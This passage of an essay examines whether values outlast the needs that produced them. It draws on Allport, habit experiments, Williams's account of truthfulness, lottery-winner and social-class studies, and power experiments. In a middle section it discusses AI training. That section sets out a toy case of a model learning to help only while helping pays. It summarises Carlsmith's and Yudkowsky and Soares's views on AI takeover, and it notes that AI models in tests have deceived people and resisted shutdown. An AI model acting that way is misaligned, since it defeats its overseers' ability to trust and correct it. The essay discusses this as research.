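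The sailor and the miser are weak evidence, because a motive that no longer serves one purpose may serve another. The sea may always have offered the sailor more than wages, and the miser may still be afraid of poverty. The mother is a better case, since none of her original motives still gives her a reason to care for the child, and some now give her reasons not to. But a critic could say that caring for the child awakened a disposition she had all along, in which case her love didn't grow out of her fear of the neighbours.

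Allport also had some experimental evidence. In one study, a researcher painted rats' ears with collodion, a liquid that dries to an irritating film. A month after the experiment began, a microscope showed no irritation, but the rats were still cleaning their ears unusually often. He also reported that factory workers who had sped up to earn a bonus kept up the pace after the bonus ended.

Allport expected behaviourists to explain such cases by cues. For example, an angler who has always fished on warm June days might feel like fishing whenever the weather turns warm. Allport replied that cues can't explain why people with a strong interest overcome obstacles and look for chances to pursue it.

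McDougall objected that if practice could turn a means into a motive, the skills we practise most should be our strongest motives, yet people mostly walk in order to get somewhere. Allport accepted this and revised his theory to say that a skill motivates us only while we are still mastering it. A toddler walks for the sake of walking, and a learner driver is eager to drive, but both skills later become mere means again. On this account, art, science and love remain motives for life because nobody ever finishes mastering them.

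On this version of the theory, the values most likely to outlast their original purpose are those that nobody can finish pursuing. A scientist who no longer needed a salary would still have unanswered questions, whereas a man who had saved towards a fixed sum might stop when he reached it. The theory fits honesty less well, because a reliably honest person doesn't seem to be trying to finish anything, and her honesty doesn't fade once it comes easily.

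### Rats, levers and habits

Psychologists later found a way to test whether an animal is acting for the sake of a result. Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011), in *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children*, describe the original experiment, which Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published in 1981. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind free. Away from the lever, they then put the rats off one of the two foods by making them ill after eating it. When the rats returned to the lever, it delivered no food, so they could learn nothing new about what pressing would bring. Rats pressed significantly less if they had been put off the food they used to earn than if they had been put off the free food. They had evidently been pressing the lever to get the particular food it delivered during training.

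In 1982 Adams varied how much rats practiced pressing a lever for food. Rats that had earned food with 100 presses pressed less once the food had been paired with illness. After 500 presses, rats whose food had been paired with illness pressed just as much as rats whose food was still good. With enough practice, pressing had begun as a means to food but apparently no longer depended on the rats wanting it.

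Later experiments showed that practice does not always have this effect. Rats that could choose between actions leading to different foods stayed sensitive to the value of each food, even after extensive training. Klossek and colleagues found something similar in 42 children aged three and four, who touched two butterflies on a screen to see clips from two different cartoons. Half the children could choose between the butterflies each time, while the others saw one at a time. The researchers then played clips from one cartoon repeatedly until it lost its appeal. The children who had been able to choose now preferred the butterfly that went with the other cartoon, but the rest showed no such preference. Both groups had watched about twenty clips in training, so the difference came from having a choice rather than from the amount of practice.

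In adults, the effect of long training has been hard to find. A 2009 study reported that people who trained for three days were less sensitive to a loss of value than people who trained for one. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments that looked for the effect and did not find it. In the first, 74 Cambridge students learned to press foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students it was safe. If practice had created a habit, the students with more training should have kept pressing the useless pedal more often, but they did not. The other four experiments were a version with loud noises, a task with rewards and two attempts to repeat the 2009 study.

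A later study, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, did induce habits with a phone game. But the most engaged players were more likely to keep acting for the sake of the result, even though they had practised and won more. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, still describe the shift from purpose to habit as difficult to reproduce in people. Repetition alone therefore poorly explains why a person would keep a value after the reason for it had gone.

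A habit is also narrower than a value, because it ties a familiar movement to a familiar setting, while a value can lead someone to do things she has never done before. The overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, but this doesn't show that pressing matters to it. An experimenter could test that by seeing whether the rat would learn a new route to the lever. Smart attributed his loyalty to his dead friend to habit, but giving a fortune to a jockey club would probably have been unfamiliar to him, so whatever would have moved him to do it was more general than a habit in the rat's sense.

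People also take a different attitude to their values than to their habits. A woman who moves from a dangerous city to a safe village may go on locking her door three times a night. If she laughs when she notices and tries to stop, it was only a habit. On Scheffler's account, she would value locking the door only if she thought it was worthwhile and saw a reason to go on doing it.

### Values that work only when people don't hold them for their usefulness

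Allport looked for the change from means to end within one person's life. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Bernard Williams explained it by the needs of a group. *Williams's Pragmatic Genealogy and Self-Effacing Functionality* (Queloz, 2018) sets out how the argument works.

Williams imagined a small society with a language but no writing. Its members need to know about dangers and opportunities, but each can be in only one place at a time, so they do better if they pool what they know. The pool is useful only if people take care to get things right and report them sincerely. But a person's sincerity mostly benefits other people. Suppose a woman finds a small spring during a drought. The others need to hear about it, but she would do better to keep quiet. If everyone were truthful only when it benefited them, their reports would be least reliable when they mattered most. The pool therefore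 works only if enough people value truthfulness for its own sake.

Queloz calls this "self-effacing functionality". A practice has it when four conditions hold:

1. The practice is useful to the people who take part in it.
2. Their motives for taking part do not depend on its being useful in the case at hand.
3. The practice would break down, or fail to do its job, if their motives did depend on that.
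4. This is the reason why they have the independent motives.

Eating sweet fruit meets only the first two conditions. People eat it because they like it, and it happens to be good for them. If they stopped liking it, they could still eat it for their health, but if they stopped valuing truthfulness for its own sake, they could not keep it up in the same way by calculating its benefits. According to the philosopher Thomas Nagel, many ethical norms, including promise-keeping and respect for property, have the same structure as truthfulness.

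*Ideas as Remedies to Inconveniences* (Queloz, 2021) traces this style of explanation to Hume's account of property, in which self-interest comes first and moral feeling later. Hume argued that a sense of duty could not have come first, because an act must already be virtuous before anyone can feel that it is a duty. People could fall into the practice without agreeing to it or promising anything, as two rowers find a rhythm.

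People don't come to value truthfulness for its own sake just by seeing that it would be useful to do so. They also need to make sense of truthfulness in terms of other things they care about. The ancient Greeks connected it with honour and shame, and later societies connected it with freedom from manipulation, equality and self-respect.

The philosopher Colin McGinn objected that showing what a virtue is good for can only give it instrumental value. Queloz answers that Williams was explaining a value people already hold for its own sake. One can consistently believe that truthfulness is valuable in itself and that it is useful for people to value it that way. A contradiction arises only if one also believes that truthfulness is *merely* useful, as does a utilitarian who encourages people to love honesty because of its good effects.

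Values of this kind should survive the loss of their rationale, because the rationale was never part of the motive. A man who tells the truth because he finds deceit contemptible doesn't check whether his listeners need the information, so he still has his reason if they stop needing it. If he told the truth to stay on good terms with people he needed, he would lose his reason once he no longer needed them.

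This argument has a gap, because Queloz's second condition concerns only the case at hand. Someone might keep an inconvenient promise because he benefits from the practice of promising as a whole. He meets the condition, since his motive doesn't depend on whether this particular promise benefits him, but he would lose his reason for keeping any promise if he became permanently independent of other people. A community that no longer needed a value might also stop teaching it, and we could learn only from history whether the value would outlast the people who had learned it from need.

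### What reflection can undo

An agent that reflects on where its values came from may find that it no longer has any use for them. In *How Genealogies Can Affect the Space of Reasons*, Queloz discusses a version of this problem that Nicholas Smyth calls continuity failure. Philip Kitcher, for example, traced the origin of morality to life in groups of 50 to 150 people, who were likely to meet again and so had reason to treat one another well. Most people now live in much larger societies, so even if Kitcher was right about how morality began, it does not follow that morality still serves the same purpose. Queloz accepts that if a practice meets a need that nobody has any more, we have a reason to give it up.

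He replies that some needs, such as sharing information and cooperating, are so general that any human society will have them. This rationale for truthfulness would survive some kinds of invulnerability better than others. Immortals and people with all the money they wanted could still be in only one place at a time, so they would need other people's reports. An agent with sensors everywhere might not need anyone's reports, but its honesty would still serve a need if others relied on what it told them, since sincerity mostly benefits the listener. The rationale would fail completely only if nobody relied on anyone else.

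Even then, reflection need not undermine the value. Queloz also argues that a practice isn't discredited merely because we can't justify it against every alternative. An agent that found its honesty useless would have some reason to drop it, but to treat that reason as decisive, it would also have to assume that only useful values are worth keeping. Smart accepted a premise of this kind, which is why he thought he ought to break his promise. Someone who saw truthfulness as part of respecting people would reject the premise and could keep the value without self-deception.

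Williams's argument is less useful to an agent that never valued truthfulness. Queloz says it can strengthen the confidence of people who are already disposed to be truthful, but it gives a determined deceiver no reason to change. Queloz also allows that if a society reliably rewarded people for telling the truth, it might no longer need them to care about truth for its own sake. People who grew up there might be just as truthful, but only while the rewards continued.

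### Two goals that agree in training

The same uncertainty about motives arises when developers train an AI, because they can reward what it does without knowing why. In an invented example, developers give a model 1,000 training cases and reward it for helping in all of them. In 980 cases, helping someone also protects the helper, perhaps because the person will return the favour. In the other 20, the helper gains nothing.

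| Cases | Number | A model whose goal is "help" | A model whose goal is "help when it pays" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, where helping protects the helper | 980 | Helps | Helps |
| Training, where it does not | 20 | Helps | Does not help |
| After the helper becomes invulnerable | All | Helps | Does not help |

Pursuing the self-interested goal would earn 98% of the available reward, because the two goals disagree in only 20 of the training cases, or 2%. If the developers inspected 50 training cases at random, they would have about a 35% chance of missing all 20. Once the helper needs no protection, the two goals disagree in every case.

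More training of the same kind would make the problem worse. If the developers added 9,000 cases in which helping benefits the helper, the goals would differ in only 20 of 10,000 cases (0.2%). If they added 200 cases in which it doesn't, the goals would differ in 220 of 1,200 (about 18%). The researchers in the German cafeteria took the second approach with people by arranging a situation in which breaking a promise would do no foreseeable harm.

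The training cases alone don't determine which goal a model will adopt. A model that learned "help" would make no mistakes on them, but one that learned "help when it benefits you" would make so few that training might never correct it. A model might also learn something else, such as doing whatever was rewarded in the most similar case. That would be closer to the rat's habit than to a value, and nobody could predict what the model would do in cases unlike those in training.

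### How human-like an AI's motives need to be

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how much it matters if training gives AIs strange motives. He wrote the essay shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic, in response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will leave AIs with a tangle of alien drives that happened to earn reward, and that a sufficiently powerful AI would pursue those drives until nothing people value was left.

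Carlsmith thinks the drives may be less alien than this. Language models learn human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from human writing early in their training, so later training can build on them. Evolution couldn't make genetic fitness our goal in this way, because our ancestors had no concept of it. He grants that a model can understand a concept without being motivated by it. Human writing is also full of people who help only when it benefits them, so a model could have human motives and still stop helping once it was no longer vulnerable.

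Carlsmith mainly argues that even AIs with strange motives could be safe enough. He accepts that an AI would ruin the world if it pursued a slightly wrong long-term goal as hard as it could, but he doesn't think people need to build AIs with such goals. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power because they object to the action itself. An agent with a rule against lying checks whether what it is about to say is a lie, rather than trying to minimise the number of lies in the world. It might refuse to lie now even if it could foresee that refusing would lead it to tell five lies later. Like truthfulness in Williams's imagined society, such a rule doesn't depend on what it achieves in the case at hand. Carlsmith compares such AIs to image classifiers, which don't see as people do but can still be reliable enough to use.

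He lists four things that affect whether an AI will turn against the people in charge of it: how satisfied it is with the best option they allow, how averse it is to the forbidden actions themselves, how much it wants to avoid the consequences of a failed attempt, and how much it wants power. Vulnerability matters most to the third. If nobody could catch the AI and shut it down, it would lose that reason not to try, but it could still be averse to the forbidden actions.

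Carlsmith criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for generally assuming that the AI is already so dominant that it would lose almost nothing by taking over. He is more concerned with earlier systems, whose options people can still restrict. His reply is fair for those systems, but it doesn't solve the problem of the 980 cases. While an AI is vulnerable, it may behave well because it rejects the forbidden actions or because it expects them to fail, and we can't tell which from its good behaviour alone.

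Carlsmith also concedes that an AI told to make money without breaking the law will make less than one without that limit, and that if it pursues profit hard enough, it may find a harmful course its scruples don't cover. He adds that strange motives make an AI's behavior in new situations harder to predict, a worry similar to Wei Dai's that human values would fail outside familiar situations. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that are smarter than people and have alien drives, though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work.

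In tests, some AI models have already deceived people or resisted being shut down. Carlsmith thinks they mostly did so for recognisable reasons, such as finishing a task, but he mentions the possibility that a drive for power or survival had become a goal in itself. If so, those models would resemble Allport's miser. A process that kept an AI honest after honesty had stopped being useful to it could also keep it protecting itself after the threats to it were gone.

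## People who became rich: lottery winners and social class

Allport's miser went on hoarding after he became rich, but he is only one case. Lotteries give better evidence of what most people do when they stop being short of money, because chance decides which players become rich.

### Winners in Sweden

In *Pocketbook Politics* (2024), Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues surveyed players of two Swedish lotteries. Some winners of Triss, a scratch-card lottery, appear on a television show, where they scratch another ticket and win between $7,000 and $700,000. Others win a monthly income for 10 to 50 years. The researchers compared Triss winners who won the same type of prize in the same year with the same odds, so only luck determined the size of the prize. In Kombi, a subscription lottery, they compared each big winner with four players of the same sex and age who had bought the same number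 of tickets but won no large prize.

In autumn 2016, Statistics Sweden, the national statistics agency, sent these people questions about politics and morals without mentioning lotteries. It received 3,362 responses, a rate of 69%. The draws had taken place 5 to 22 years earlier.

The table shows how much each extra $100,000 changed people's answers, in standard deviations. The standard error indicates how far chance might have moved the estimate, and the last column gives the resulting 95% confidence interval.

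| Attitude | Effect of $100,000 | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition to taxes on capital | 0.044 | 0.016 | 0.013 to 0.075 |
| Moral views that suit the rich | 0.005 | 0.015 | −0.024 to 0.034 |
| Opposition to redistribution | −0.001 | 0.016 | −0.032 to 0.030 |
| Trust in people generally | −0.008 | 0.016 | −0.039 to 0.023 |
| Belief that one can succeed without cooperation | 0.012 | 0.017 | −0.021 to 0.045 |

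Winners became more opposed to taxes on wealth, property and inheritances, which would have cost them money. The effect was modest. If it grew in proportion to the prize, the average left-wing voter would have to win about $2.3 million to adopt a right-wing voter's opinion of these taxes. The estimated effect on the moral questions was close to zero, and its confidence interval excludes an effect as large as the one estimated for taxes.

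*The Causal Effects of Wealth on Political Participation and Political Preferences* (Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives the wording of the moral questions. People rated how far they could defend seven kinds of behaviour, from 0 (never) to 10 (always): claiming sickness benefit while healthy, travelling without a ticket, evading tax, buying services on the black market, paying for sex, driving drunk and speeding.

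The researchers wanted to test a theory that people who become richer buy more "immoral goods" and then relax their moral views to match, so they scored the answers by how well they suited a rich person. Rich people have little use for sickness benefit or free bus rides, so leniency about those two lowered the score, while leniency about the other five raised it. A winner who became one point more lenient about everything would raise her total by only three points (5 − 2), so the index could understate a general loosening of morals. But the researchers also looked at each question separately and found almost no effects either.

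All seven questions concern cheating, vice or reckless driving, and none covers generosity, loyalty, courage or keeping promises. They also measure people's opinions rather than their behaviour. A winner might condemn tax evasion as firmly as before but stop visiting her sick neighbour.

Many winners had also spent much of their money by the time they answered. Ten years after a win, only about a fifth of the prize still appeared in official records of wealth, though these leave out things like cars and some home improvements. When the researchers adjusted for the money that winners probably still had, the effect of $100,000 on attitudes to capital taxes rose to 0.113. The effect on moral views rose to 0.049, with a standard error of 0.033. The estimate for moral views is compatible with no effect, but also with one as large as the effect on attitudes to capital taxes.

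Recent winners may have changed more, but the evidence is weak. For each $100,000 won, their moral views shifted by 0.037 in the direction that suited them, while the views of people who had won before 2005 shifted by 0.021 in the opposite direction. The difference was barely significant, and it was one of 35 such comparisons, about two of which would be significant by chance alone. The study is therefore good evidence that a win does not permanently change these moral views, but weaker evidence about people who still have the money.

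Brännlund and colleagues suggest that moral outlooks may depend little on a person's economic position, or that people form their attitudes early and rarely change them. If the second explanation is right, growing up in security could still produce different values from growing up in need.

### Other studies of winners

Powdthavee and Oswald (2014), in *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?*, found larger changes in Britain. Using a yearly survey of the same people, they found that winners moved towards the Conservative Party. Winners were also more inclined to think that ordinary people already get a fair share of the nation's wealth, which suggests that some people's concern for equality depends on not having much money.

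But the evidence came mainly from 541 wins of £500 or more, which probably averaged less than £3,000. Brännlund and colleagues calculate that the British result implies a shift of about 1.5 standard deviations per $100,000. Their own estimate for a similar question, about where people place themselves between left and right, was 0.022, nearly 70 times smaller. A few thousand pounds does very little to relieve shortage, so it is hard to believe that such wins change people's politics so much.

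An American study gives some evidence that the Swedish prizes weren't simply too small to change people's values. In 2006, Daniel Doherty, Alan Gerber and Donald Green reported on a survey of 342 lottery winners. Of the prizes people had won alone rather than in a group, 83% were worth more than $1 million, compared with about 0.3% of the Swedish prizes. People who had won more were keener to abolish the tax on inherited estates, but the researchers found no significant effect on answers to five other questions about economic policy. With only 342 winners, they could easily have missed small effects.

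Crime is a measure of behaviour rather than opinion. In the United States, men in the poorest tenth of the population are 60 times as likely as men in the richest tenth to be sentenced to prison within a five-year period. If lack of money were the main cause, winning a large lottery prize should make people more law-abiding. *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?* (Cesarini, Isen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by matching lottery winners to criminal convictions in Sweden and to prison records in the United States.

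In Sweden, winning $100,000 raised the chance of a conviction within seven years by an estimated 0.19 percentage points, compared with an average of 3.77%. The increase was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval excludes a fall of more than 0.11 points. Winners were also no more likely to become suspects, so better lawyers probably don't explain the lack of a significant rise in convictions. The American results were similar.

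The same confidence interval includes a rise of almost half a percentage point, so the study is stronger evidence that money doesn't make people law-abiding than that it doesn't corrupt them.

Voting might also reveal a change in values, since it takes time and a single vote almost never decides a national election. Brännlund and colleagues found that winning the lottery had no effect on whether Swedes voted. *The Causal Effect of Affluence on Voter Turnout* (Geys and Sørensen, 2025) found that a lottery win in the years just before an election raised turnout by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points. *Do the rich ditch politics?* (2025) compared identical Swedish twins who differed in wealth, and found that wealth had no detectable effect on voting and possibly a negative effect on other civic participation. None of this suggests that money greatly changes people's sense of civic duty.

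### Whether needing others makes people kinder

The lottery studies provide little evidence about kindness, but hundreds of other studies have compared how people of different social classes treat others. Researchers usually measure class by income, education and occupation, or by asking people where they think they stand in society.

According to the risk-management account in psychology, people with little money cannot easily pay for repairs or childcare, so they rely on relatives and neighbours and learn to help them in return. This predicts that poorer people will show more prosocial behaviour (acts that benefit others, such as giving, helping and cooperating). It also suggests that people might become less kind if they no longer needed anyone. The resource account predicts that richer people will be more prosocial, because they can more easily spare the time and money that helping takes.

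Early experiments supported the risk-management account. *Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class on Prosocial Behavior* (Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle, 2015) describes four studies that Paul Piff and colleagues published in 2010. Poorer participants gave more points to strangers in two economic games, thought people should give a larger share of their salary to charity, and were more willing to help a partner who had arrived late.

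*Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff, Stancato and colleagues, 2012) reported seven studies of dishonest or selfish conduct. In two of them, upper-class drivers broke the law more often than lower-class drivers. In the laboratory, upper-class participants were more likely to take valued goods from others, lie in a negotiation and cheat to improve their chances of winning a prize. But when the researchers prompted people to think about the benefits of greed, lower-class participants said they were as willing as upper-class participants to behave unethically. This suggests that attitudes to greed matter more than wealth.

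These results now look doubtful. The laboratory samples were small, and the psychologist Gregory Francis calculated that even if the effects were real, there was only about a 2% chance that all seven studies would find them. He suspected that unsuccessful results had gone unpublished. *Social status and unethical behavior* (Jung, Smeets and colleagues, 2023) repeated the two field studies with enough observations to detect the original effects, and found no sign that people of higher status behaved worse. It did not repeat the other five studies.

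Korndörfer and colleagues used surveys, most with thousands of respondents, and found the opposite of what Piff had reported. People of higher social class were more likely to volunteer and to give to charity, and they gave a larger share of their income. They were also more trusting and trustworthy in a game with a stranger.

The finding about charity seems to contradict the familiar claim that the poor give a larger share of what they have. In one American survey, donors with an average income of about $10,500 gave 4.3% of it, while donors averaging about $158,000 gave 2.1%. But those figures leave out non-donors, and poor households are less likely to give. If 20% of poor households and 80% of rich ones gave at these rates, poor households overall would give an average of 0.86% of their income and rich ones 1.68%.

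*Social class and prosociality* (2025), by Junhui Wu and colleagues, tested the two accounts by combining 1,106 results from 471 studies of 2.34 million people in 60 societies. People of higher class were slightly more prosocial, with a correlation of 0.065. If class and prosociality both followed a bell curve, about 52% of people in the upper half of the class scale would be in the more prosocial half of the population, compared with 48% of people in the lower half.

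This is strong evidence against the idea that needing others makes poorer people more prosocial overall. It is weaker evidence about what would happen to a particular person who stopped needing others, because the studies mostly compare different people, and class includes much besides money.

The correlation between social class and helping was 0.079 when people had to give up something real, and 0.039 when they only said what they intended to do. This fits the resource account, because stating a good intention is no harder for the poor than for the rich. The correlation was 0.065 when other people could see the behaviour and 0.016 when they could not, which the researchers treat as no difference between classes.

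The result for private behaviour is harder to explain with the resource account. A private gift costs a poor person as much as a public one, so if cost explained the whole gap between classes, the gap should be about the same in public and in private. Wu (2025) suggests in *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial* that richer people may gain more from a good reputation. If so, their extra generosity would depend on a vulnerability they still have, the need for other people to think well of them. But only a few studies compared public and private behaviour.

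### Contact and cost

In *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior*, Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke (2026) argue that each account is right in different situations. They think people who are used to depending on others will feel obliged to help someone they meet face to face, but a lack of money will hold them back when helping is expensive.

They tested this by reanalysing the 245 studies in Wu's data that measured both objective class and actual behaviour. When people did not meet the person in need, the correlation between class and helping was 0.12 if helping cost money and 0.08 if it did not. When they dealt directly with that person, the correlation was 0.02 whether or not helping cost money. Direct contact therefore removed most of the difference between classes, but it did not make poorer people more helpful than richer people, even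 when helping cost no money.

The researchers also looked for the effect of dependence in a German survey. People of lower class felt less in control of their lives, and people who felt less in control spent slightly more time caring for others. This difference in sense of control accounted for only 0.003 hours (about 11 seconds) of care per working day for each point on the class scale. The survey's question about control is also a poor measure of dependence on other people, because someone with nobody to rely on may also feel that her life is out of her control.

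Their experiment tested dependence more directly. They gave 958 people either $0.50 or $2 and let them share it with a partner who had nothing. Half the participants could divide the money as they liked. The others knew that the partner could reject the offer, in which case neither would be paid. People shared an average of 52 cents when the partner could reject the offer and 36 cents when the partner could not.

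Stark and colleagues take this as evidence that feeling connected to others makes people more generous. But a completely selfish player would also offer more to a partner who could cancel the payment, just as the stronger firm in the repeated game had to consider what it would lose from a breakdown. The 36 cents are more informative, because those participants had nothing to fear from their partners. Just over two-thirds of the sharing remained when the partner had no power to cancel.

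Having more money also made people give more, but a smaller share of what they had. Participants with $2 shared an average of 68 cents, or 34%, while those with $0.50 shared 20 cents, or 40%. Whether the richer participants were more generous therefore depends on whether generosity is measured by how much the partner receives or how much the giver sacrifices. Bierson's infinitely rich giver raised the same difficulty.

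### What money leaves in place

Lottery winners still fall ill, have to obey the law and eventually die. They also still need other people, and the Swedish winners seem to have known this, since they were no more likely than anyone else to think a person can succeed without cooperation.

The lottery winners' moral views may have stayed the same because most of the reasons for honesty and safe driving still applied to them. The police could still fine them for speeding, and a drunk driver could still kill them. This limits what we can learn from their views about whether values persist once the reasons for them are gone.

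Most of the winners had also not been in serious need before they won. Sweden's extensive welfare system gave even the players who won nothing some protection against poverty. Spread over 20 years, $100,000 adds about $6,000 a year to a person's income. A prize of about $400,000 would match the pay gap between a Swedish nurse and a Swedish doctor, and few people would expect nurses and doctors to have very different morals.

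The winners were also adults who had learned their values before they won. Studying their children partly tests whether money matters more while people are still growing up. In Sweden, Cesarini and colleagues found that a parent's prize had no significant effect on whether a child had a conviction by the age of 25. But the estimate was imprecise, and is consistent with a fall in the conviction rate of up to 0.92 percentage points per $100,000, compared with an average rate of 10.78%.

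A lottery prize weakens the reason for thrift more directly than the reason for any other value. Yet earlier research summarised by Brännlund and colleagues found that Swedish winners spent their money gradually and invested a substantial share of it safely. They also mostly kept working, and a $100,000 prize reduced their earnings the following year by only about $1,200. They might have been careful out of habit, as Allport would have expected. But it is also sensible to be careful with money that can run out, and only eight of the 3,362 responses came from people who had won more than $1 million.

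## Experiments that give people power or more time to live

Experimenters can let one participant decide what another is paid, so that for an hour she has nothing to fear from him. They can also ask people to imagine living decades longer than they expected. The participants remain mortal and dependent on other people, as lottery winners do. Experimenters assign the power or the imagined years at random, just as lottery winners are chosen at random. Studies of real managers lack this advantage, because selfish people may be keener to become managers.

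These experiments mostly measure choices in the moment, which can change while values stay the same. *Future Time Perspective*, a commentary on research into how people perceive time, describes a 1973 study in which seminary students on their way to give a lecture on the Good Samaritan passed a man slumped in an alley. Those in a hurry were far less likely to help him, but running late probably hadn't changed what they believed about helping strangers. A changed choice is better evidence of a changed value if it lasts or carries over to unrelated decisions.

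### Making someone powerful

*Interpersonal Power* (Sturm and Antonakis, 2015) defines power as the discretion and the means to impose one's will on others asymmetrically. Most experiments on power do not give participants this kind of power. In the most common method, participants write about a time when they controlled whether someone else got something that person wanted. The comparison group writes about a time when someone had power over them, or about what they did the day before. Other researchers assign people to play a boss or a subordinate, or use subtler cues, such as seating them in the professor's chair instead of the visitor's. Fewer experiments give participants real control over other people's pay.

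Sturm and Antonakis object that asking participants to write about power reveals the purpose of the experiment. Someone who has just described being powerful, and who must then choose between herself and others, can guess what the experimenter hopes to see and may act as she thinks powerful people act. Someone who has written about yesterday gets no such cue, so a difference between the two groups may reflect the stereotype of power rather than its effects. Role-playing has the same problem. When experiments use real money, participants pay for what they choose, and if they do not know that other people have more or less power, they cannot easily work out what is being compared.

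Recalling a time when they had power may not even make people feel powerful. Imada (2022), in *Power, Reputation, and Cooperation*, describes a large study by Heller and Ullrich, with plans fixed in advance, in which it did not. Imada also tried recalled episodes and word puzzles about power, and neither had that effect.

### The average effect

*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants. It compared people whom experimenters had made to feel powerful with people made to feel powerless. On average, the powerful were 0.08 standard deviations less prosocial. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from −0.26 to 0.11, so the data are compatible with power making people modestly less prosocial, slightly more prosocial, or no different.

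The individual results ranged from −2.20 to 1.89, far more variation than chance would produce. Zhu and colleagues tested ten possible explanations. Age, sex, culture and the method of inducing power made no detectable difference, but two features of the situation did.

| Situation | Number of results | Effect of power on prosocial behaviour | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people could see the behaviour | 10 | 0.75 | 0.32 to 1.17 |
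| Nobody could see it | 13 | −0.37 | −0.76 to 0.02 |
| Visibility not specified | 83 | −0.11 | −0.27 to 0.06 |
| The appeal stressed benefits to the helper | 11 | 0.72 | 0.33 to 1.12 |
| The appeal stressed benefits to others | 6 | −0.07 | −0.43 to 0.30 |

Zhu and colleagues think that power turns people's attention to their own goals, which include looking good. If so, the powerful were generous in public because they still wanted other people's good opinion, a vulnerability that their power had not removed. Wu suggested much the same about the rich.

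The result for visible behaviour is weakly supported, though. All ten effects come from four works. Two of these, a thesis by Yang Chi and a paper by Yang and colleagues, list groups with the same size and proportion of women, so the meta-analysis may have counted the same people twice. Their four effects average 1.54, while the other six average 0.62. In more than a dozen rows of the full data table, the effect is also negative while its confidence interval is entirely positive. Somebody may have reversed the signs of the effects and forgotten to change the intervals, but the overall average is so close to zero that a few wrong signs could matter.

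### Power and moral identity

An average near zero could also mean that power makes some people kinder and others more selfish. DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, looked for this in a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment. They compared people by moral identity, which is roughly how central being moral is to a person's self-image. Feeling powerful went with more selfish behavior among people with a weak moral identity and less selfish behavior among people with a strong one. The researchers traced the difference to moral awareness, finding that power made people with a strong moral identity quicker to see that a situation raised a moral question and made the others slower.

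This fits one of Wei Dai's suggestions, that power reveals the values people already had. On that view, whether fairness survives when someone no longer has to fear other people depends on the person. It would survive in those who cared about it for its own sake, but not in everyone else, who had been fair out of fear.

But DeCelles and colleagues, like many researchers, asked participants to recall a time when they had power. A person who prides herself on her morals may remember settling a quarrel fairly, while someone else remembers getting his own way. They would then start the next task with different examples in mind, and those examples might explain the difference in their behaviour. The survey avoids this problem, but it can't show that power caused anything.

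In 2001, Serena Chen and colleagues gave some participants a subtle cue of power by seating them in a professor's chair. According to Sturm and Antonakis, power was associated with altruism in this research, but only among people who were already inclined to attend to others' needs.

### Leaders with real money

In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019) followed Sturm and Antonakis's advice and paid people according to what their leaders decided. They recruited 445 business students, made 177 of them leaders at random, and analysed the choices of 149. Each leader had either one or three followers, who sat anonymously in the same room. The leader chose once between either three or four ways of dividing the money, and the followers had no say.

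The table shows what each choice paid, and how many leaders made it.

| Choice | Leader | A single follower | Each of three followers | Leaders with three options (76) | Leaders with four options (73) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | €11.00 | €9.50 | €9.50 | 32% | 16% |
| Prosocial | €10.50 | €10.50 | €10.50 | 43% | 33% |
| Selfish | €13.50 | €6.50 | €8.50 | 25% | 29% |
| Very selfish | €18.50 | €0.50 | €6.50 | Not offered | 22% |

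A quarter of the leaders took money from their followers when they had three options, and half did when they had four. Giurge and colleagues treat the extra option as extra power because it gave leaders more discretion. It was also a bigger temptation, because the very selfish choice paid the leader €7.50 more than the default, while the ordinary selfish choice paid only €2.50 more. The extra option may therefore have let some leaders act on values they already had, since someone who would wrong a stranger for €7.50 but not for €2.50 would take the money only when the fourth option was available.

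The number of followers is a better test because it changed how many people the leader had power over without changing what the leader could gain. It made almost no difference to selfishness, with 39% of leaders with one follower taking money, compared with 36% of those with three.

Having more followers did seem to affect how the leaders reasoned. After learning about their power, but before dividing the money, they considered three moral dilemmas, including whether a doctor should give a patient in pain a fatal overdose, and ranked the considerations that mattered most to them. The researchers scored the share that appealed to principles of justice or the common good rather than to self-interest, approval or existing rules. The average was 39%, and leaders with three followers scored about 6.6 percentage points lower than leaders with one.

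The dilemmas had nothing to do with the money, so they come closer than the payments to measuring a change in values. But the leaders completed only one questionnaire, minutes after hearing about their role. The link from reasoning to behaviour is also uncertain. In one version of the analysis, leaders who reasoned in a less principled way were more selfish, but this result disappeared when the researchers accounted for factors such as age, sex and education.

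Although nobody could punish the leaders or find out who they were, 57 of the 149 (38%) gave up 50 cents so that their followers would be paid as much as they were. This restraint is at least as relevant here as what the other leaders did. Hobbes would have had more trouble explaining it than Hume, who expected both humane feeling and the habit of justice to restrain people who had nothing to fear.

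Giurge and colleagues mention another experiment that bears on Hume's weak creatures. Handgraaf and colleagues (2008) found that more power made people more self-interested when they divided money, but that this effect shrank when the other person was entirely powerless. Perhaps people bargain with someone who is merely weak but feel responsible for someone who is helpless. If so, an agent that nobody could resist might treat people better than one that was only somewhat stronger. But an experiment with small sums of money is weak evidence for this, and Stark's participants gave less to partners who could not reject their offers.

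### Being free of other people's power

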